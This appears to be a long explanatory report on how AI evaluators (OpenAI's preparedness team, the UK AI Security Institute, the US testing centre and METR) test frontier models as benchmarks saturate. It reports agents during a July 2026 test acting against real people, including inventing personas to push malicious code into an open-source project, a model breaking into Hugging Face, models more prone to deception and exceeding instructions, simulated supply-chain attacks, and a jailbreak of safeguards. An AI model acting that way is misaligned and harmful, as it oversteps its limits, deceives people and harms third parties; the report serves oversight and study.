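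The most relevant new test contains 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 32 of them (78.05%) and stayed below the indicative threshold for High. In other tests the model had to speed up the training of a small language model, or improve an existing model within five hours on a single chip. These tasks are much closer to a research engineer's work than repairing public Python libraries, but they will also become saturated. OpenAI had already rebuilt one of the five tests, a set of data science competitions, with problems from 2025 and 2026, and it admits that the new version is closer to saturation than the original.

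In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI released at the High level for self-improvement. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company for admitting this but doubted that its precautions would be enough when they mattered most. Under the 2025 framework, the High level in this category requires stronger security but does not prevent a release.

The clearest case of test results changing what OpenAI did comes from a different category, cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) explains that, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra was at the "Critical" level. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

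The same episode showed that the policy was out of date. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite only on 18 August, eleven days after the warning, and explained that most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its systems. Another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities, which is a more serious failure for a framework built around measuring abilities than a faulty coding benchmark.

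### Who checked the tests, and when

The duty to test arguably drove OpenAI to find the faults. It created Verified explicitly as part of its preparedness work, reasoning that a company can't track dangerous abilities with tests it doesn't understand. Both later audits make the same point. If OpenAI had wanted only flattering scores, it would have had little reason to pay engineers to look for faults in its benchmarks.

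The timing weakens this case. OpenAI audited Verified after scores had stalled, and it recommended Pro before reporting any check of Pro's hidden tests. Under the framework, staff were to reassess evaluations "as needed", with no deadline. Some of the delay was hard to avoid, though. In 2024 GPT-4o failed two-thirds of the tasks in Verified, so its failures gave reviewers little help in finding the broken ones. Failures became a useful guide only after models could solve most of the fair tasks.

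OpenAI's safety decisions depended only weakly on the faulty tests it used for months. The scores were one input among several, first for a level that did not block releases and later for a threshold that was not defined by any coding score. This limited role is largely why the framework withstood two bad benchmarks.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it also had a commercial interest in the results. The Decoder suggested that a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of models that anyone can download, so retiring Verified may have suited OpenAI. The incentive was clearer with Pro, on which Codex with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 in the Artificial Analysis index, against 64 to 84 on the other tests. The switch to DeepSWE raised its overall score from 65 to 76, above the 73 of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. However, Artificial Analysis made that switch itself, and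 OpenAI's evidence against Verified began with its own GPT-5.2. OpenAI also published worked examples from Verified that anyone can compare with the original code.

OpenAI now favours privately written tests, which are less likely to leak into training data but harder for outsiders to check. CAIS could run Pro itself, which is how it discovered that models were able to copy answers on the benchmark. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the test based on 41 bugs from the company's internal experiments unless OpenAI gives them access.

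## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also needs developers' agreement to test unreleased systems. It has tested more than 30 frontier systems since November 2023. In that time it has had to keep building harder cyber tests, while its mandate and its place in government have barely changed.

### Mandate, money and staff

The institute grew out of a task force that the British government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes its purpose as studying the most advanced AI of the day and whatever came next, so that progress would not surprise Britain or the rest of the world. Its mandate covered both open-source and restricted models, and both safety and security. Better models do not make the institute obsolete, because its job is to study whichever models are most advanced at the time.

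The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The new name suggested a narrower focus on crime and national security, but the institute's list of publications shows no clear change in subject. In spring 2025 it released RepliBench, which tests whether a model could copy itself to other computers without human help. In 2026 it published work on flattery by chatbots and on whether models would sabotage safety research.

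By February 2024, AISI had hired 23 researchers in about four months, and by May its technical team had more than 30 people. AISI reported after its first year that building the early sets of tests had taken thousands of hours. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. Through its Alignment Project, AISI also funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026, the Alignment Project had £27 million from a group of partners and had chosen 60 projects.

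According to its website, the institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Because it is part of a ministry and not a regulator with its own statute, ministers could merge or close it without a new law.

### Access by agreement

The UK government has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere. The institute said in its review of 2025 that all three include commitments to work with it. Such memoranda normally have no legal force. A research partnership with Google DeepMind covers shared data and joint publications, and Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to collaborate on tests of high-risk abilities and safeguards. Parliament would have to legislate to give the institute a right to see models.

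Developers' goodwill has given the institute unusually deep access to their models. In its cyber tests, it can switch off the filters that developers use to block misuse, which an ordinary customer can't do. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published in October 2025 on their voluntary work with the British institute and its American counterpart to strengthen safeguards. A law could make a company hand over a model, but this kind of work probably also needs engineers at the company who want the test to succeed.

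The institute can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 it found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If every American developer denied it access, the institute could still study abilities a few months behind the frontier. That would help it advise the government, but it would come too late for pre-deployment testing of the leading models.

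### From short puzzles to whole networks

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarises two years of results. The institute sorts its shorter cyber tasks into four levels, from novice to expert. In 2023 models began to complete apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience. They succeeded on just over 10% of these in early 2024 and on about half by late 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years of experience.

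The institute also measured this progress by the length of the tasks that models could complete, using expert estimates of how long each task would take a skilled person. The length of task that models complete half the time rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It was doubling about every eight months, which the institute treated as an upper bound on the doubling time.

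If the length of tasks models could complete had doubled every eight months, it would have risen from one hour in mid-2025 to 20 hours in about mid-2028. But a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 20-hour network, in most of its attempts in May 2026. The comparison is rough, because attacking a whole network differs from solving a short task and the institute allowed far more computing on the network. Even so, anyone who had planned replacement tests around the eight-month figure would have run out of tests about two years early. By May 2026, the institute had revised its estimate of the doubling time to a few months.

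| Date of results | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Apprentice-level tasks | Just over 10% solved |
| Late 2025 | Apprentice-level tasks | About 50% solved |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 runs; GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

After April the institute built a series of harder simulated networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presents results from the hardest, Zero Energy. The network was meant to settle whether a model could beat a better-defended target, a question The Last Ones had left open. Its designers gave it stronger security controls than The Last Ones and planted no weakness for the model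 to find. They also had its security design reviewed, according to the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Both Astra models solved the institute's hardest cyber test in every completed run. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its runs. The institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public would not get the same performance. The NCSC nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

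Zero Energy went from impossible to easy between one OpenAI model and the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on it were evidence that the model could not break into a fairly secure network unaided. The test can still distinguish between other companies' models, which the institute had not yet tested on it, but it can measure little except speed and cost for OpenAI's next model. The institute may have shared its results with OpenAI privately, but it published them on 1 December, after OpenAI had released both Astra models, so nobody else could use them to judge those models before release.

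The institute's biology tests became outdated earlier. It had written more than 280 open-ended questions on biology and a similar number on chemistry. Specialists, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, and models first beat the biologists in 2024. The institute could still use other tests. It asked models to write full laboratory procedures, graded them on a ten-point scale and checked selected ones in a real laboratory. It also compared non-experts who used AI with others who had only the internet. The odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus were 4.7 times higher with AI (the plausible range was 2.8 to 7.9). Such studies take far longer than a question set, but they come closer to measuring how much a model helps someone who lacks expertise, which is what governments worry about.

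### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026 the institute was comparing a new simulated network with an older one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with open internet access and with the developers' cyber filters off. On the morning of 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), they found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs, in 19 separate ways.

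In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for nine of the ten runs, about one in five of its 43 attempts. That rate is a poor guide to how often the model would do this elsewhere. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going outside it. But agents acted this way in other runs where they had everything they needed.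 The institute could not establish when the agents had realized that their targets were real.

Staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, but the agents' activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and general network security caught the problem late. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned that detection after the fact would not be enough (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

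The institute had also given earlier models open internet access and judged the risk acceptable. It admitted that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. Test conditions, like test questions, can therefore go out of date, with worse consequences because an outdated environment can expose people outside the test to an attack.

OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed comparable incidents in their own testing. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a stunt to advertise how powerful the new models were. That suspicion is less plausible for the institute, because it is a government body that sells no models and the incident was embarrassing for it. The institute published its account in August, notified the people affected, and said it intended to have METR, an outside evaluator, review the case.

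Before restarting its highest-risk cyber tests, it made three changes:

- Staff must now justify giving agents internet access, which had been routine in these tests, and can restrict where the agents connect.
- Monitoring follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- Designers assume that a capable model may try to exceed its task, and check that the intended route to a solution works.

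Most testing resumed at the start of October, but the institute said that this completed only the first phase of work. The riskiest tests had been out of use for about two months.

During that period the institute created a new test based on the accident. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, it checked whether the model would behave as Mythos 5 had. It used a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so nothing the tested model does reaches a real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model behaved this way more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. According to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026), the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of simulations. A model may recognise such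 a simulation, but few testing bodies could have replaced their riskiest work in any form so soon after stopping it.

### Seventeen days without new models

The White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic received in September came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, links it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Kelly adds that Anthropic had twice declined within a month to submit a model to the institute. Neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared.

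A senior American official told Politico that holding models back until US agencies had seen them "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the policy had not stopped the institute from testing GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier. American agencies may have finished with that model sooner.

The figure of 17 days seems to count from Politico's report of the request on 24 September to the Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. It is approximate, because the companies must have received the request before Politico reported it. All three models were already public by then. If the companies had complied, the institute lost its chance to test those models before release, and the reversal restored access only to later models.

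The institute's own accident interrupted its most dangerous tests for much longer than the White House's request did. However, the institute had the power to prevent and fix the accident, but had no such power over the request.

### Did the findings change a release?

The institute's influence is easiest to see in safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing a government annual report, write that the institute identified dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations. Its staff have found ways around the protections of every system they have tested, but this has become harder. For certain malicious requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to defeat one model's safeguards as they had needed for a model released six months earlier. Developers had their own reasons to strengthen those protections, so the institute deserves only part of the credit.

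There is much less evidence that the institute has changed a decision about whether to release a model. Anthropic had already decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the think tank CEPA, reports that the institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the model's safety, and that it published its evaluation within a week. CEPA reads the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure. This overstates the findings, because the networks in the evaluation were weakly defended.

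OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the institute had found more unsanctioned attacks in it than in its predecessors. The release may still have been reasonable, since the institute had disabled filters that protect the public version, but a cautious developer might have treated the finding as a reason to wait.

A more suggestive case came on 28 September, the day the institute published that finding. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. The institute had seen very similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra. But *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes the decision as seemingly unilateral, which suggests that OpenAI relied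 on its own tests and judgement. Jackson approves of the outcome but objects to a private company making the decision.

### How much weight goodwill can bear

In three years, the institute has outlasted the government that founded it, continued its research through a change of name, and survived disclosing a serious failure of its own. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. Its access also recovered in substance. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and by 1 December the institute had published tests of the model with its safeguards off. OpenAI is unlikely to have allowed that if it wanted to keep the institute at a distance.

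However, the same administration that blocked access later restored it, and could block it again. Parliament could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, which would deal with a reluctant developer. But if Washington told that developer not to share a model, the company would have to defy one government or the other, or delay its British launch. The law would give Britain a stronger bargaining position than it had in September, but would not guarantee access.

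Developers may also have kept cooperating because they have had to give up little. The institute finds weaknesses that companies are glad to repair, and none of the cases above shows it stopping or delaying a launch. If its results regularly delayed products, developers would have a commercial reason to stop cooperating, and no law would prevent them. Under the present arrangement, more influence over releases could therefore reduce the institute's access. There is little sign that it has softened its results to keep companies' favour, since it has published unwelcome findings about companies it depends on. However, its independence has not yet been tested by a case in which a developer stood to lose months of sales.

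### Proposals for a second act

By October 2026, the institute's role was openly debated. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described it as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew louder. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that the British government was preparing to press for tougher security measures and international regulation. In its own, milder plan, published the next day, the institute offered to help developers establish best practice that could later feed into formal technical standards, and said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

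In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that the institute shift some of its effort from pre-release testing to supporting British companies that test and audit AI systems. The industry already employs about 12,500 people and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. The institute could maintain Inspect, its free testing software, as a common standard. It could also help define what a firm must be able to do before it tests AI for power grids and other critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could then certify the firms that qualify. Ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit.

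They also suggest that it take on one or two difficult research problems with ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. Candidates include verification technology and a way to identify AI agents and trace what they do. Because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers, they think the institute could act as an honest broker on such questions. They warn against overstretching its technical staff, and they don't think it should fund research or lead the adoption of AI in public services.

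These proposals would make the institute much harder to disable with a request from Washington, because certification rules and verification research do not depend on seeing a model three weeks before everyone else. But the government would learn little from them about what a particular model can do before its launch. Zero Energy shows why early access is difficult to give up, since an institute that had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol would have had no warning of what the next OpenAI model could do.

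## The US testing centre and its three names

The British institute's American counterpart has had three names. The US government set it up in the Department of Commerce as the AI Safety Institute, after a 2023 executive order on AI. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under all three names it has tested frontier models that developers submit voluntarily.

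### From safety to standards

The centre belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency more than 120 years old. Its original task was to develop tests and guidelines and address the risks of advanced AI. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it, he complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the new duties.

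The centre kept much of its testing work. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations of AI abilities that threaten national security, although Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. He also gave it two duties with a more competitive purpose. It would compare American AI with rival countries' AI and look for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and it would represent American interests against "burdensome" regulation abroad.

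People disagreed about how much the change mattered. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, relayed the view that the core mission had survived under a new name. Carvao (2025) thought the new name signalled a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition.

Both were partly right, because the centre went on testing American models before release, but its best-known publications were about Chinese ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covered the performance, cost, security and censorship of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that in 2026 the centre put a newer model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the American frontier.

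### What the agreements allow

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the institute, which gave it access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Like the British agreements, these memoranda of understanding are not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

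Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the public had never seen. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under memoranda that the government had renegotiated to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI plan.

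Under the arrangement described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests, and some can take place in classified settings, which matters because a realistic test of a dangerous ability may involve secret information. The government then shares what it learns, and the developer decides whether to change its product. NIST's description mentions no particular benchmark and stresses that the agreements leave room to respond to new advances. The centre can therefore change its tests without asking five companies to sign again.

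The number of evaluations is harder to interpret. NIST did not list the 40 or say whether any had changed a launch, and a quick check of one ability might count the same as a month's work.

### One scale for changing tests

To cope with worn-out benchmarks, the centre combines results from many tasks across several benchmarks into a single capability score. It uses a statistical method based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so that solving a hard task counts for more than solving an easy one.

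On the centre's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 91% chance if it scored 400 points higher, and about 67% if it scored 120 points higher. In principle, the centre can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one and keep the same scale, as long as enough models have been tested on both.

In July 2026 the American and British testing bodies used the scale to assess Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's launch and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. The timing was good because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

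Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the network in one of ten attempts. The testers also used ExploitBench, Carnegie Mellon University's benchmark of known software flaws. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program on any of its 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

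These tests could still rank Kimi K3, but they were already becoming less useful for comparing the strongest models. Four closed models had finished The Last Ones before Kimi K3 did. Kimi K3's place on the centre's scale depended on ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. By early September GPT-6 Astra had completed ExploitBench. A common scale can't separate models that complete every task, so the centre still needs somebody to write harder tasks.

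### Money, leaders and publications

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Ambitious benchmarks cost so much that the centre could not replace many of its tests each year without help from universities, other agencies or Britain.

The centre also lost two directors within about three months. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly had to leave after four days. It was widely believed that the reason was the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to a Democratic congressman's letter to Lutnick (Khanna, 2026). Chris Fall took over but resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026). In November the head of NIST was still filling in as acting director. The technical staff can run tests without a permanent director,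 but an acting director with another full-time job will find it harder to defend an unwelcome result.

In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. At the end of that month, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication resume, arguing that the centre's research helps the companies that build models and benchmarks (Budd, 2026).

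The centre published its Kimi K3 assessment in July despite the pause. But the assessment covered only hacking, and Khanna complained in August that the centre had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers, and published test questions can end up in models' training data. But secrecy also means outsiders can no longer tell whether the centre's tests have become too easy. The British institute published its results on Zero Energy, so anyone can see that the institute needs a harder network.

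Some less prominent work continued through 2026. NIST lists an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy, a research partnership with the non-profit OpenMined, and a review of ways to monitor AI systems after their release.

### The June 2026 order

The new executive order followed Anthropic's April announcement of how well Mythos could hack. President Donald Trump signed it on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because he feared a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create two things.

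One was a classified benchmarking process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Officials would use it to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would decide which models had crossed it. The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the trusted partners who get early access.

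News reports usually described those 30 days as coming before public release. The order puts them before release to the trusted partners, which is normally earlier. Thirty days should be enough for a typical pre-deployment test, but "up to" 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still be within the framework.

The order requires officials to develop and maintain the process but contains no benchmark or score, so they can replace a saturated test without a new order. This avoids the mistake Congress made with ozone. But the benchmarks are classified, so neither the public nor most developers can check whether anyone has replaced them. They also cover only hacking. A model that was dangerous only because it could help make a biological weapon would not be "covered", and the government would have to rely on the centre's older agreements to test it.

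On paper, the order also sidelined the centre. It gives the main tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the agency for civilian cyber defence. They must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI.

Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order created the basis for a workable system but regretted that it left participation voluntary. According to a separate article in Just Security, the administration could have made the scheme compulsory only by relying on an existing law or asking Congress for a new one. The Commerce Department used an existing law ten days after the order was signed.

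### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Export controls restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad and can stop a company from sharing it with foreigners inside the country. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied them to two Anthropic models that were already on the market.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
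| 12 June | The government bars all foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic cannot check users' nationality and switches the models off for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |
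| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to point out several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that NSA reviewers also raised concerns.

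Anthropic repeated the exercise on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If so, the evidence did not show that Fable 5 was more dangerous than products already on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The government may have worried more about what else a bypass might unlock than about those flaws, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Its reasoning is hard to assess because the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern.

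Pre-deployment testing had not prevented any of this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days after the model's release, a much narrower finding by another company led to its withdrawal from the market.

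The centre's staff then tested the old safeguards and a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says the staff agreed that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is awkward for the government because it suggests that its own specialists thought well of the protections in place when it acted. The centre's report would show whether they had reservations.

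The ban meant that a company could be penalised for not cooperating with voluntary testing. Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models when he lifted the controls. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company did not meet its obligations or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier, along with their safeguards, and offered staff and computing power to help with the tests.

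OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 but, without being ordered to, agreed to a limited one and waited 12 days for clearance. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats the two cases together as licensing in all but name. The think tank also sees a stark contradiction with the June order, which disclaims any mandatory licence. Calling it a contradiction goes a little too far legally, because the disclaimer covers only what that part of the order authorises and does not affect the government's other legal powers. But "licensing" seems a fair description of what developers now have to expect.

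### A new name and new managers

The third name followed an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*). Unlike the 2025 change, this one seems to have been mostly about vocabulary. A change in who directs the staff was more important.

That change had begun months earlier. Around April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. Budd's June letter fits this account, because he addressed it to them and only copied Lutnick. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to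 White House* (2026), which relayed an article in The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. By November two former officials had told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

The arrangement puts the testers close to people who decide on releases and also under officials with other aims. Cairncross's office asked developers in September to keep new models from the British institute.

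### Whether the testing grew stronger

Supporters of the move think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They can point out that the centre's best year for access was also the year it lost most of its independence. Five companies had signed agreements by May, compared with two in 2024. After June, developers knew they might lose a product if they ignored a government request. None of the British institute's findings is known to have stopped a launch, whereas the American government withdrew two models and delayed a third within a month.

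Critics doubt that this power rests on better tests. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was approving models through an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. In August, five Democratic senators questioned its opaque standards for judging a model's risk (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Other critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry.

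Some worry more that particular companies will be treated unfairly. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that considered the centre's voluntary tests sufficient, warned in May that any compulsory checkpoint would become a political tool. The Center for American Progress makes much the same argument about the system that followed, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

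The government's power over releases clearly grew, but there is much weaker evidence that its testing improved. The June ban began with a report from Amazon, and the centre's known contribution was checking the repair afterwards. The centre's budget and lack of a permanent director suggest that its capacity did not keep pace with its new importance. The NSA has far greater resources and may be running excellent tests in secret. If so, the country could be better protected even as the centre declines.

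Outsiders cannot find out. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finished its testing framework in August but did not release it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. At the end of October, the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce the most important documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

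## METR and other outside evaluators

The US testing centre has largely stopped publishing its findings, so the public depends more on private organisations to learn what frontier models can do. These outside evaluators test models or review developers' safety claims, and are independent of both the government and the developer. The best known is METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its reputation comes largely from a chart showing how long a task AI models can complete without help. METR has changed the tasks used for the chart twice since March 2025, and much of its recent work involves no test tasks of its own.

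### How METR measures a time horizon

METR reports a model's performance as a length of time, whereas most benchmarks report a percentage. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) describe the method as part of a statistical critique in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

METR starts by timing software engineers on tasks that each have written instructions, such as a request to write a function, and a program that scores the result. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's human time. If three engineers succeed in 32, 64 and 128 minutes, the human time is 64 minutes. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable timings, often because too few people succeeded.

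Models then attempt the same tasks several times, and the same program scores them. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the number of minutes a task takes a human, and p is the model's chance of completing it. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power of α/β.

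Suppose the fit gives α = 6 and β = 1. The model completes 88% of 16-minute tasks, 50% of 64-minute tasks and 12% of 256-minute tasks, so its time horizon is 64 minutes. Someone who needed it to succeed 80% of the time would have to limit it to tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can keep working. METR ignores the time the model takes, which may be a few minutes for a task that takes a person all morning.

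### Three task sets in twenty months

The first set, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that most of them took people eight hours or less. On these tasks, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

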